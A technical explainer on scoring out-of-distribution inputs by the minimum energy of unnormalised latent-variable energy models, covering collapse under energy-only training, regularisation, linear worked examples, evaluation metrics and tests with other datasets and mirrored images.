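# Minimum energy as an out-of-distribution score in unnormalised energy models

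## What is the minimum energy of an input, and how does it become a score?

An energy model is a machine-learning model that assigns each input a number, its energy, which is low when the input fits what the model has learned and high when it does not. The term comes from statistical physics, where low-energy states are the probable ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data, such as a street photograph given to a model trained on chest X-rays. If familiar inputs have low energy, high energy might indicate that an input is OOD.

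Some energy models are trained only to lower the average energy of the training data. Their training has no term that raises energy anywhere else, and nobody computes the constant that would turn the energies into probabilities. It is therefore not obvious that the energy of such a model can serve as an OOD score. Whether it can depends first on how the score is defined.

### The best explanation of an input

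LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, treat energy as a measure of how compatible several variables are with one another. Some of those variables come from the world, such as the pixels of an image. Others are latent: hidden quantities that nobody supplies and that the model adjusts to explain what it received. Write x for the input, z for the latent variable and E(x, z) for the energy of the pair. The minimum energy of the input is then

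E*(x) = min over z of E(x, z).

In their face detector, a function gives a small number when a face fills an image window and a large number otherwise, and z picks the window. The minimum energy depends only on the window with the smallest number, so a photograph with one face in the corner gets a low minimum energy even though nearly all of its windows get large numbers.

In *Inference for latent variable Energy-Based Models (EBMs)*, Canziani gives a two-dimensional example. The training points lie close to an ellipse that reaches 2 units from its centre horizontally and 1.5 vertically. The latent z is an angle, which a decoder turns into the point (2 cos z, 1.5 sin z), and the energy is the squared distance from the input to that point. Minimising over z finds the point on the ellipse nearest the input, so E*(x) is the squared distance from the input to the ellipse. An input at (2.1, 0)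 gets 0.01 and one at (3, 0) gets 1. The centre, (0, 0), gets 2.25, although it is the average of the data and a score based on distance from the mean would rate it the most typical input.

### Free energy and its zero-temperature limit

The minimum ignores every value of z except the best one. The free energy counts them all:

F_T(x) = −T log Σ exp(−E(x, z)/T),

where the sum runs over all values of z, and an integral replaces it when z is continuous. T is a positive number, the temperature, that sets how much the poorer explanations contribute.

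As T falls to zero, the free energy turns into the minimum energy. Suppose z has K possible values. The largest term in the sum is exp(−E*(x)/T), so the whole sum lies between that term and K times that term. Taking −T log of both bounds gives

E*(x) − T log K ≤ F_T(x) ≤ E*(x),

and the gap, T log K, shrinks to nothing with T.

At ordinary temperatures, minimum energy and free energy can rank inputs differently. For example, if a latent variable has two values, input A might have energies 1 and 1, and input B energies 0.8 and 5. By minimum energy, A is more unusual than B, at 1 against 0.8. At T = 1 the order flips, with free energies of 0.31 for A and 0.79 for B, because both latent values explain A fairly well and this lowers its free energy. Below a temperature of about 0.29, the two scores rank the inputs in the same order again.

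When z is continuous, a volume takes the place of the count K:

F_T(x) = E*(x) − T log ∫ exp(−(E(x, z) − E*(x))/T) dz.

The integral roughly measures how much of the latent space has an energy within T of the minimum. Around a smooth, isolated minimum in d dimensions, it shrinks in proportion to T^(d/2) as T falls, so the correction is of the order of T log T and vanishes too. In *Training latent variable Energy-Based Models (EBMs)*, Canziani divides the integral by the size of the latent range, which turns it into an average and changes the result only by T times a constant. At the centre of the ellipse, this averaged version is 2.94 at T = 1, 2.45 at T = 0.1 and 2.28 at T = 0.01, approaching the minimum of 2.25.

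In practice people mostly minimise, because the integral takes a lot of computation when z has many dimensions, as Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. The term "free energy" has several meanings here. Canziani uses it for the minimum (the zero-temperature free energy), papers on predictive coding use it for the energy they minimise, and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) computes a free energy from a classifier's outputs, which is a separate score.

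### Why the partition function drops out

Energies can become probabilities. The usual recipe, applied to the minimum energy, is

p(x) = exp(−E*(x))/Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E*(x′)) dx′.

Z is the partition function, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For images, it is an integral over every possible image, which is generally impractical to compute. An unnormalised model is an energy model that people use without computing Z.

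Ranking inputs does not require knowing Z. Taking logarithms gives −log p(x) = E*(x) + log Z, and log Z is the same for every x, so an input with higher energy has lower probability. Inputs can still be ranked by energy when the integral that defines Z is infinite and p(x) does not exist.

The argument holds only for one fixed model. Two models have different partition functions, and Dawid and LeCun add that energies come in arbitrary units, so an energy of 40 under one model and 12 under another do not show which input is stranger. Energies from one model before and after retraining are not comparable either, so a threshold does not carry over. Even within a fixed model, the minimum energy can order inputs differently from the density obtained by treating exp(−E(x, z)) as a joint distribution and summing out z. That density is based on the free energy at T = 1, and inputs A and B above show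 the difference.

### The scoring procedure

In energy-only training, the optimiser finds a good z for each training input, then adjusts the model's weights to lower the average energy. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, warns that this objective is tempting but generally insufficient, because it does not stop the model from collapsing, which means giving every input low energy.

After training, the weights stay fixed. For each new input x, the procedure starts from some initial z and runs gradient descent on z alone to lower E(x, z). The final energy is the score. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), which studies layered networks whose energy is the sum of their squared prediction errors, records the energy both before and after this descent. The energy measures how well the model's first guess fits at the start, and what remains unexplained once z has been adjusted.

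Gradient descent does not always reach the true minimum, so the recorded energy is an upper bound on E*(x). In the ellipse example, the input (0, 0.5) has a minimum energy of 1, at the top of the curve. A search that starts near the bottom settles at the bottom, where the energy is 4 and any small step raises it. Using several starting points helps. Every input needs the same starts and the same number of steps, because otherwise scores may differ only because the searches were different.

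LeCun and colleagues describe detection as comparing an energy with a threshold. The usual way to set the threshold is to score in-distribution data held out from training. Training lowers the energies of the training inputs, so a threshold based on them would tend to be too low. Ramos, Hammad and colleagues (2026) use held-out data in this way for particle-collision events in *Probabilistic Energy-Based Neural Networks for Uncertainty-Aware Collider Data Analyses*. They compute an event's energy for each of two class labels and keep the smaller. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these energies on a validation set and flag any event above it. Their training differs from energy-only training because it maximises the likelihood of the correct label, but the scoring steps are the same.

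By construction, such a threshold wrongly flags about 1% of familiar inputs. Ramos and colleagues also treat that 1% as an estimate of how much noise contaminates the events they accept. This doesn't follow, because the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass depends on their energies and can't be estimated from familiar validation data. False alarms can also outnumber correct flags when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are unfamiliar and the detector catches all of them, it also raises roughly 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in eleven is right.

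### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes being OOD from being an outlier. A rare input from the training distribution can have a high energy without any shift in distribution. The 1% of in-distribution inputs above the threshold are such outliers.

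Distribution shift comes in two main forms. Covariate shift changes how inputs look without changing their labels, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones or cartoons replace photographs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the distribution of labels given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Semantic shift brings in new classes, as when a model of cats and dogs receives an aeroplane. Li and colleagues call semantic shift near OOD when the new inputs resemble the old ones in some way and far OOD when they are more distinct.

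Definitions of near and far OOD vary. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near OOD as semantic shift alone and far OOD as semantic shift combined with a change of appearance. It treats inputs with only covariate shift as in-distribution, because a classifier should still label them correctly. This convention is awkward for an energy model trained without labels, because its score depends only on x and it isn't trained on which changes of appearance preserve a label. A blurred photograph of a cat may well get a high energy, which counts as a detection or a false alarm depending on the convention.

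### AUROC and FPR95

Most comparisons between scores use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half.

Suppose three in-distribution inputs have energies 1, 2 and 5, and three OOD inputs have energies 3, 4 and 6. That makes nine pairs.

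| OOD energy | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 5 | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | higher | higher | lower | 2 |
| 4 | higher | higher | lower | 2 |
| 6 | higher | higher | higher | 3 |

The OOD input has the higher energy in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the OOD inputs tend to have lower energies, so a detector that flags high energies does worse than guessing. The AUROC depends only on the order of the energies, so doubling them all or adding log Z to each doesn't change it.

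FPR95 uses a single threshold. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as the percentage of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only three in-distribution inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them. The threshold is then 5, the detector accepts the OOD inputs with energies 3 and 4, and FPR95 is 2/3. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of the shifted inputs and counts the in-distribution inputs flagged by mistake, which gives 1/3 for the same six energies. FPR95 figures from papers with different conventions are therefore not comparable.

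AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Karmacharya and colleagues report an AUROC of 72.6 (out of 100) and an FPR95 of 83.8 for their own method on SSB-Hard, a difficult set of unfamiliar object classes. The score therefore ranks a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image correctly nearly three times in four, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images also accepts more than four in five of the unfamiliar ones.

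### One input or a whole batch

We can also use the energies of individual inputs to test whether a batch of data, such as a day's images from one hospital, has shifted as a whole. The simplest test compares the batch's mean energy with the mean on held-out in-distribution data.

Averaging over many inputs makes a shift in energy far easier to detect. Suppose in-distribution energies follow a bell curve, and a shift moves the whole curve up by a fifth of its standard deviation. The AUROC for single inputs is then about 0.56, barely better than guessing. But the mean of 400 independent inputs has a standard error of one twentieth of a standard deviation, so the same shift moves the batch mean by four standard errors. A clear difference in mean energy between two datasets is therefore no evidence that the score can separate individual inputs. It also doesn't show which inputs are responsible,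 since a few extreme energies can raise the mean by themselves. If the 400 inputs are frames from one video, they are not independent, and the standard error is larger.

The mean can also miss a shift. If a batch's energies cluster tightly around the old mean, the mean would not move, but a histogram would show the change. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) compares image datasets by the mean and spread of their energies under a model of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The energies of its four noise-like datasets were high and tightly clustered, with an average mean shift of 2.92 and an average spread ratio of 0.22. The paper notes that these two numbers do not determine the full distribution of energies.

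## If training only lowers energy on the data, why is energy not low everywhere?

Energy-only training adjusts a model's weights W to minimise the average minimum energy of its N training inputs:

L(W) = (1/N) Σ E*(xᵢ; W).

Training that only lowers energy on the data minimises what Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues call the energy loss in *A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning*. No term in this loss penalises low energy on inputs outside the training data. If energies cannot be negative, a model that gives every input zero energy has the lowest possible loss. Training can end there only if the model can represent such an energy function, and many models can't.

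### What maximum likelihood adds

The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the training data most probable. With p(x) = exp(−E*(x))/Z, this means minimising

(1/N) Σ E*(xᵢ; W) + log Z(W).

Log Z does not affect how inputs are ranked, but it matters during training because Z changes with the weights and grows when the energy falls anywhere. Lowering every energy by 5 reduces the energy term of the negative log-likelihood by 5 and raises log Z by 5, so the likelihood does not change. The energy loss omits log Z, so the same change lowers it by 5.

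The gradient of log Z is minus the average gradient of the energy over samples from the model. Each step of likelihood training therefore lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of inputs to which the model currently assigns high probability. Computing the gradient of log Z takes a lot of computation. For a model of points in a plane, Ranzato and colleagues replaced the integral in Z with a sum over a grid of 101 by 101 points, about 10,000 points. A third dimension would take the same grid past a million points, and an image has hundreds of dimensions or more. Energy-only training avoids this computation by leaving out log Z, so something else has to keep energy high away from the data.

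### How a flexible energy collapses

Suppose the energy is the squared output of a neural network that maps x to a single number. Setting the last layer's weights and bias to zero gives the lowest possible loss, which is zero, but it also gives every input zero energy. This is collapse. Without the squaring, the loss has no minimum, because the last layer's bias can be lowered without limit, and this lowers every energy by the same amount.

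CBLL's *Energy-Based Models*, a web page from Yann LeCun's laboratory at New York University, shows that the answer depends heavily on the architecture. Its models learn the relation y = x² from sample pairs, and the loss is the average squared energy of those pairs. In the first demonstration, a network with 20 hidden units predicts y from x, and the energy is the distance between the prediction and y. For a given x, the energy as a function of y is a V. Training can move the tip of the V but can't flatten it, so lowering the energy at the right y leaves it higher at other values of y. Ordinary regression works this way, with squared error as both the energy and the loss, as Zhou, Sprague and colleagues (2025) note in *Energy-Based Flow Matching for Generating 3D Molecular Structure*.

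The second demonstration uses the same loss and task but feeds x and y to separate networks and defines the energy as the distance between their outputs. Both networks learned to ignore their inputs and produce the same constant, so the energy surface became flat.

### Two pixels, one latent direction

A model of two-pixel images shows how energy can stay high where there is no training data. Both pixels have mean zero, the left has variance 4, the right has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The model approximates an image x as zw, where w is a unit vector and the latent variable z can be any real number. The energy is the squared residual, ||x − zw||².

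If w makes an angle θ with the left-pixel axis, the best z is the projection of x onto w, and the minimum energy is the squared distance from x to the line through w:

E*(x) = (x_R cos θ − x_L sin θ)².

Averaged over the training data, this is 4 sin²θ + 0.25 cos²θ, which equals 0.25 + 3.75 sin²θ. A line along the right pixel gives an average energy of 4, and a diagonal line gives 2.125. Training turns the line until it lies along the left pixel, where the average is 0.25. Then z copies the left pixel, and the minimum energy is x_R².

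Some energies rose even though the loss had no term that raises energy. At any angle, the image (1, 0) has energy sin²θ and the image (0, 1) has energy cos²θ. These add up to 1, so turning the line towards the data lowers one and raises the other by the same amount. The same holds in higher dimensions. With d pixels and k orthonormal latent directions (each of length 1 and at right angles to the others), the energy averaged over all images of length r is r²(1 − k/d), whichever directions the model learns. Training can only redistribute energy among these images. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and 50 latent directions, the average is about 94% of r², so many images still have high energy.

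If the two-pixel model has two latent directions, k equals d and the total is zero. Any two different directions can be combined to reach every point of the plane, so every image has zero energy, including images nothing like the data.

The training loss can't be used to detect this failure, because it is lower for the collapsed model (0) than for the useful one (0.25). Testing on held-out familiar images doesn't help either, because the collapsed model also gives them zero energy. Anyone who picks the number of latent dimensions by the lowest energy on familiar data will therefore pick a collapsed model.

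### Contrastive and regularised methods

LeCun (2022), in *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, divides the ways of preventing collapse into contrastive methods and a second group of regularised and architectural methods. A contrastive method lowers energy on the data and raises it on other samples. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) gives a simple version that adds max(0, m − E(x̂)) to the loss for each contrast sample x̂. This term raises the sample's energy only while it is below the margin m. Dawid and LeCun also count maximum likelihood as contrastive, because the log Z term in its loss raises energy on samples from the model.

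Regularised and architectural methods instead limit how much of the input space can have low energy. The limit may come from the model's structure, as in the two-pixel model with one latent direction, or from a penalty. LeCun says that with some architectures, lowering the energy of the data points is enough to give the energy function the right shape. Energy-only training relies on this.

The main argument for regularised methods is that contrastive methods scale poorly with the dimension of the data. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) argues that the number of samples whose energy contrastive methods must raise grows exponentially with dimension. This argument is strongest against methods that try to raise energy everywhere. Contrastive methods can also pick samples close to the data, which takes far less computation but leaves the energy of distant regions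 unconstrained.

The line between contrastive and regularised methods is not sharp. Score matching trains a model through the slope and curvature of its energy at the data points. Dawid and LeCun classify it as a regularised method, but Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, list it among the methods that share one contrastive structure. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, describe a third group, which avoids collapse by blocking the gradient through one of two paired networks.

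A penalty also needs the right strength. Terver and colleagues trained networks to give two altered versions of the same image similar features, and added a penalty to keep the features spread out. A simple classifier then used those features to sort images into ten classes. It was 90.9% accurate with a penalty weight of 10 and 27.2% accurate with a weight of 0.1, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy is only indirect evidence about the energy, but the weaker penalty clearly did little good.

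### Limiting what the latent variable can explain

In a model with latent variables, the energy is flat if every input has some z that reconstructs it well. The remedy is to limit how much information z can carry, so that only inputs like the training data can be reconstructed well.

Ranzato and colleagues used 10,000 points along a spiral in a plane to test several limits. All the models below learned by lowering the average energy of those points, and their energy was entirely or mainly reconstruction error. PCA (principal component analysis) reconstructs each point from its position along a few straight directions. K-means replaces each point with the nearest of a fixed number of prototypes. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a code and reconstructs the input from that code.

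| Model | What the code can hold | Energy after training |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | one number | low along a straight line |
| PCA | two numbers | zero everywhere |
| K-means | a choice among 20 prototypes | low along the spiral, but bumpy |
| Narrow autoencoder | one number | slightly better than PCA's line |
| Narrow autoencoder | two numbers | flat |
| Wide autoencoder | 20 numbers | flat or nearly flat |
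| Sparse model | 20 numbers, mostly near zero | a groove along the spiral |

The sparse model has as many code units as the wide autoencoder that collapsed, but its units are active so rarely that each carries about 0.14 bits on average. All 20 together carry at most 2.8 bits, whereas a choice among 20 prototypes can carry 4.3 bits. So the amount of information in the code matters more than its width for preventing collapse.

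A model that avoids collapse can still fail to give all the data low energy, as the narrow autoencoder shows. One number is enough to specify a point's position along the spiral, so in principle this model could have given the whole spiral low energy, but gradient descent found a solution only slightly better than a straight line. Ranzato and colleagues warn against reading too much into a two-dimensional example.

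Adding noise to the latents has a similar effect. If noise disturbs z before the decoder uses it, two inputs with nearly the same code can't have separate reconstructions, so the model has to use its distinguishable codes for the data. This only works if something bounds the range of z. Otherwise the encoder can spread the codes so far apart that the noise no longer matters. The variational version that Dawid and LeCun describe addresses this by penalising how strongly the distribution of z depends on the input.

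Penalties on the size of z have the same loophole. Doubling the decoder's weights and halving z leaves the reconstruction Wz unchanged but cuts a squared penalty on z to a quarter. Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun's *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks* describes how this happens in sparse models. The codes become tiny, the decoder's filters grow without bound, and training fails even though the loss keeps falling. A common fix is to rescale the filters to a fixed length during training. The paper instead makes the encoder and decoder share weights, so that large filters also produce large codes, which reconstruct the input badly and raise the energy.

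### The linear case

A linear model makes it possible to see exactly which term is missing. Let

E(x, z) = ||x − Wz||²/(2s²) + ||z||²/2,

where s² is the variance the model allows for reconstruction errors and the second term penalises large latents. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

z* = (WᵀW + s²I)⁻¹Wᵀx.

Write C for the matrix WWᵀ + s²I. The same solution can be written as z* = WᵀC⁻¹x, and the residual is then x − Wz* = s²C⁻¹x. Putting both into the energy gives

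E*(x) = ½ xᵀC⁻¹(s²I + WWᵀ)C⁻¹x = ½ xᵀC⁻¹x.

This is half the squared distance of x from the mean, measured in units that are longer in the directions where C is larger.

Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, treat the same model as a probability distribution. Integrating over z makes x normally distributed with covariance C, so

−log p(x) = ½ xᵀC⁻¹x + ½ log det C + constant.

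The log-determinant is the same for every x, so for a given W the minimum energy and the likelihood rank inputs identically. But the log-determinant depends on W, so it affects training. It comes from integrating over z instead of taking the minimum. With larger weights, a narrower range of z fits each input well, and this narrowing affects the integral over z but not the minimum.

In the two-pixel example, with s² = 0.25 and one latent direction along the left pixel, the weight w can now be any size. The left pixel contributes 2/(w² + 0.25) to the average energy and ½ log(w² + 0.25) to the log-determinant term.

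| w² + 0.25 | Average energy from the left pixel | Log-determinant term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The sum is lowest at 4, the variance of the left pixel. In general, Tipping and Bishop show that maximum likelihood matches C to the data's variance in each direction the latents cover. The energy alone keeps falling as w grows, for every input that W can reach, whether or not it resembles the training data.

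The harm depends on the number of latents. With one latent direction, the energy approaches 2x_R², which gives images the same ranking as the model with the squared residual. The energy no longer reflects how large the left pixel usually is, but it is still high when the right pixel is unusual. With two latent directions and no limit on the weights, the energy of every image approaches zero.

A limit on the weights prevents this collapse, and the kind of limit determines what the model learns. Suppose there are two latent directions, each of length 1, and the penalty on z stays in place. The squared weights add up to 2, so the diagonal entries of C add up to 2.5. The average energy, ½(4/C_L + 0.25/C_R), is lowest when C_L = 2 and C_R = 0.5. The energy doesn't collapse, although without the penalty two directions gave zero energy everywhere. The ratio of the two entries is 4 to 1, which matches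 the ratio of the pixels' standard deviations, not the 16 to 1 ratio of their variances. Energy-only training with a cap on the total squared weight therefore learns which pixel varies more, but understates the difference in variance.

Also requiring the two directions to be orthonormal would be too strict. WWᵀ would then be the identity matrix whatever the data look like, and the energy would be 0.4||x||², which depends only on distance from the mean. Orthonormal weights are useful when there are fewer latent directions than pixels, as in PCA, because training can still determine which directions the weights cover.

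The error variance s² needs a limit too, because a larger s² lowers every energy, and training would raise s² if it were adjustable. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (2024) derives the energy of predictive coding networks from normal distributions, and the full formula includes the logarithms of the determinants of the error covariances. If the covariances are constant, these logarithms are too, and they can be dropped. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* fixes every error covariance to the identity matrix.

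Fixing the variances doesn't keep the weights from growing, however. The 2024 survey presents alternating between finding the best latents and adjusting the weights as a way to maximise likelihood. In the linear model above, this procedure doesn't maximise likelihood, because using a single best z leaves out ½ log det C, the term that stops the weights from growing.

Deeper networks have the same problem. *JPC* (Innocenti, Yun-Farmbrough and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimised energy of a predictive coding network with linear layers as a squared prediction error rescaled by the inverse of a matrix S. For two layers of weights, S is I + W₂W₂ᵀ, which is C with s = 1. Doubling W₂ and halving W₁ leaves the network's prediction the same but enlarges S, so the energy falls for any error in the column space of W₂.

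The top layer can also allow low energy everywhere. In the unsupervised network that Stenlund (2025) describes in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, no higher layer predicts the top latents, so they have no error term and can take any value without penalty. If the layers are linear and all at least as wide as the input, each can copy the one below, and every input has zero energy. A layer narrower than the input prevents this. Some networks also penalise the top latents, but this again has no lasting effect unless the weights are limited.

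## What do other datasets, mirrored images and fitted Gaussians each test?

When a model has limited capacity, energy-only training lowers the average energy most by covering the directions in which the training data vary most. Inputs that vary in other directions leave a residual, which gives them high energy.

Suppose a linear model of 28 by 28 pixel images has 50 latent directions, which account for 90% of the variance of the training images. The residual for familiar images is then 10% of their variance. If unfamiliar images have the same total variance but it is spread evenly over all 784 directions, the 50 latent directions account for only about 6% of it, leaving a residual of about 94%. The average energy of unfamiliar images is therefore more than nine times that of familiar ones, even though training used only familiar images.

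Unusual variation along the directions the latents cover leaves no residual. In the two-pixel model with one latent direction along the left pixel, the energy is x_R², so the image (20, 0) has zero energy even though its left pixel is ten standard deviations from the mean. Only the latent variable, which is 20, shows that the image is unusual. Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, therefore score the latents as well as the reconstruction error, using two variational autoencoders. One has only one or two latents, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. The other has around 1,000, which gives unfamiliar images more room to get latents unlike those of familiar images.

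The best capacity depends on the unfamiliar data, which nobody has in advance. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, varied the capacity of several reconstruction models and found no setting that worked well for every pair of datasets. For one model, which rebuilds images from a bank of stored codes, adding depth and enlarging the bank raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.92 when the model was trained on images of clothes and the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits. The same change lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 when the training images were house numbers and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of objects.

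There is some evidence that limited capacity also helps energy models that don't reconstruct their input. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) trained networks that map an image directly to an energy, using three methods other than energy-only training. Narrowing the networks' internal layers to a fifth of their width improved detection of other image datasets in all six combinations of training method and training data, by 2% to 68%. These gains may be somewhat overstated because the team chose its models using OOD validation images, some from the same datasets as the test images.

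### The average energy of shifted data

For a linear model, the minimum energy is the quadratic E*(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a matrix and x is measured from the training mean. If the energy is the squared distance to the space spanned by the latent directions, A projects x onto the directions orthogonal to that space.

The average of a quadratic energy over any dataset depends only on the dataset's mean m and covariance S. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own trace, and moving the first factor to the end doesn't change a trace. So xᵀAx = tr(Axxᵀ). The average of xxᵀ is S + mmᵀ, which gives

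average energy = tr(AS) + mᵀAm.

The first term measures the spread of the new data in the directions the model leaves unexplained, and the second measures how far their mean has moved in those directions. In the two-pixel model, A's only nonzero entry is a 1 for the right pixel, so the average energy is the right pixel's variance plus its squared mean.

| Change to the training images | Right pixel's variance | Right pixel's mean | Average energy |
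|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swap the two pixels | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Add 1 to both pixels | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Halve the contrast of both pixels | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Double the left pixel's contrast | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Halving the contrast makes the images score as more in-distribution than the training data. Doubling the left pixel's contrast has no effect, because the latent variable compensates for the change.

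If both pixels follow normal distributions, swapping them multiplies the average energy by 16, but the AUROC is only 0.84. Many swapped images have a right pixel close to zero by chance, and these get low energy.

### Another dataset

The most common test is to score images from a different dataset. These images differ in content, but usually also in brightness, contrast and complexity, any of which can raise or lower the energy. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the energy reflects content, and a low one is hard to interpret because a drop in contrast can offset a rise in energy caused by new content.

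Graham and colleagues tested a plain autoencoder trained to lower its reconstruction error on the training data, with no contrast examples. They used the same error as the score, computing it from the encoder's code without searching for a code that gave a lower error. After training on SVHN (photographed house numbers), the autoencoder separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) with an AUROC of 0.994. When it was trained on CIFAR-10 instead, the AUROC was 0.032, so the house numbers nearly always had the lower error. Graham and colleagues attribute this to texture, saying that a model of complicated images can also reconstruct simpler ones.

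Adding the two AUROCs helps check whether the ranking of images depends on the training data. If both models ranked images in exactly the same order, say by complexity, the sum would be 1, because exchanging the datasets only reverses each comparison. Perfect detection in both directions would give 2. The sum is 1.03 for SVHN and CIFAR-10, which suggests that the choice of training data made little difference to the ranking. It is 1.17 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Different rankings can also produce a sum near 1, so such a sum doesn't prove that the rankings are the same. Still, the 0.994 on its own makes the score look much better than it is.

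Elflein and colleagues tested smoothness more directly. They averaged random-noise images over blocks of increasing size and scored 1,000 images at each size. Energy models trained without labels on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothes, assigned lower energy to the smoother images. A version trained with labels did not show this pattern.

Elflein and colleagues chose averaging because it keeps the mean brightness fixed, but it also reduces contrast. The average of a 16 by 16 block of independent pixels has a sixteenth of the standard deviation of a single pixel. The lower energies may therefore come from low contrast as much as from smoothness, but in either case the energy responded to something other than content.

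### Mirrored images

Mirroring avoids most of these confounds. It rearranges an image's pixels without changing their values, so brightness and contrast stay the same. The mirrored image is also just as complex as the original. In the two-pixel model, mirroring swaps the pixels, which raises the average energy from 0.25 to 4.

In a PCA model, mirroring can't lower the average energy of the training data. It only reorders the pixels, so the variances along the principal directions stay the same, though the directions change. The model's k latent directions already capture as much of the training data's variance as any k directions can, so they can't capture more of the mirrored data's variance. If mirroring also moves the mean, the second term of the formula can only add energy. This guarantee doesn't extend to other datasets, as the halved contrast showed.

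But the average may not rise. Suppose both pixels have variance 2.125 and their covariance is 1.875. The data still have variance 4 along one direction and 0.25 along the other, but the direction with more variance is now the diagonal where the pixels are equal. Training aligns the latent direction with this diagonal, so the energy becomes (x_L − x_R)²/2. Swapping the pixels doesn't change any image's energy, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are more like this second pair, because they tend to have similar brightness.

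In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) define a distribution of images as symmetric under mirroring if each image is as probable as its mirror image. If a distribution is symmetric, no score can separate the originals from their mirror images better than chance. The condition applies to the whole distribution, not to single objects. A left hand differs from its mirror image, but left and right hands appear about equally often, so mirroring barely changes a collection of hand photographs.

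Most natural scenes come close to this symmetry, but written characters lack it, so mirrored digits should be easier to tell from the originals than mirrored scenes. The separation should still be imperfect, because mirrored 0s, 1s and 8s look much like ordinary digits apart from their slant. If a detector flagged every mirrored image of the other seven digits but could only guess on these three, its AUROC would be about 0.85 (0.7 for the seven it catches, plus half of 0.3).

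Published results partly agree with this prediction. Using a variational autoencoder's likelihood estimate as the score, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.59 for left-right mirrored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.50 for mirrored CIFAR-10. A method that combines several statistics of a generative model reaches 0.81 on MNIST and 0.51 on CIFAR-10. But the same two scores reach only 0.50 and 0.52 on mirrored SVHN, which also consists of digits.

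Graham and colleagues flipped images top to bottom and left to right. The table compares their plain autoencoder with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. To score an image with the diffusion model, they add noise at up to 100 different levels, use the model to restore the image each time, and average the standardised errors.

| Training images | Autoencoder, top to bottom | Autoencoder, left to right | Diffusion model, top to bottom | Diffusion model, left to right |
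|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.590 | 0.504 | 0.886 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.632 | 0.505 |
| CelebA | 0.532 | 0.499 | 0.933 | 0.503 |
| SVHN | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.582 | 0.616 |

The role of symmetry is clearest with faces. With the diffusion model, the AUROC is 0.933 for upside-down faces and 0.503 for left-right mirrored ones. Both flips keep every pixel value, but a face looks roughly the same in a mirror and quite different upside down.

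Symmetry doesn't explain the autoencoder's results, though. Its AUROC for upside-down faces is only 0.532, and for mirrored house numbers it is at chance, while the diffusion model reaches 0.616. The flipped images differ from the originals in ways that a score can use, but the autoencoder's error hardly reflects them, probably because most of that error comes from fine texture, which looks much the same after a flip. The same autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.994 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, so a score can separate two datasets almost perfectly and still be almost insensitive to how the parts of an image are arranged.

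A classifier trained on both original and mirrored images gives a better idea of how much evidence of a flip remains in an image. Lin and colleagues trained one on Instagram photographs of people, and it distinguished mirrored photographs from originals with 92% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80% when the network received random crops, and to 74% when the training photographs also contained no text. The three networks were 55% to 59% accurate on F100M, a second photo collection, where guessing would give 50%. An energy model has a harder task because it never trains on mirrored images. Still, an energy score that did no better than chance on such photographs would fail to capture information they contain.

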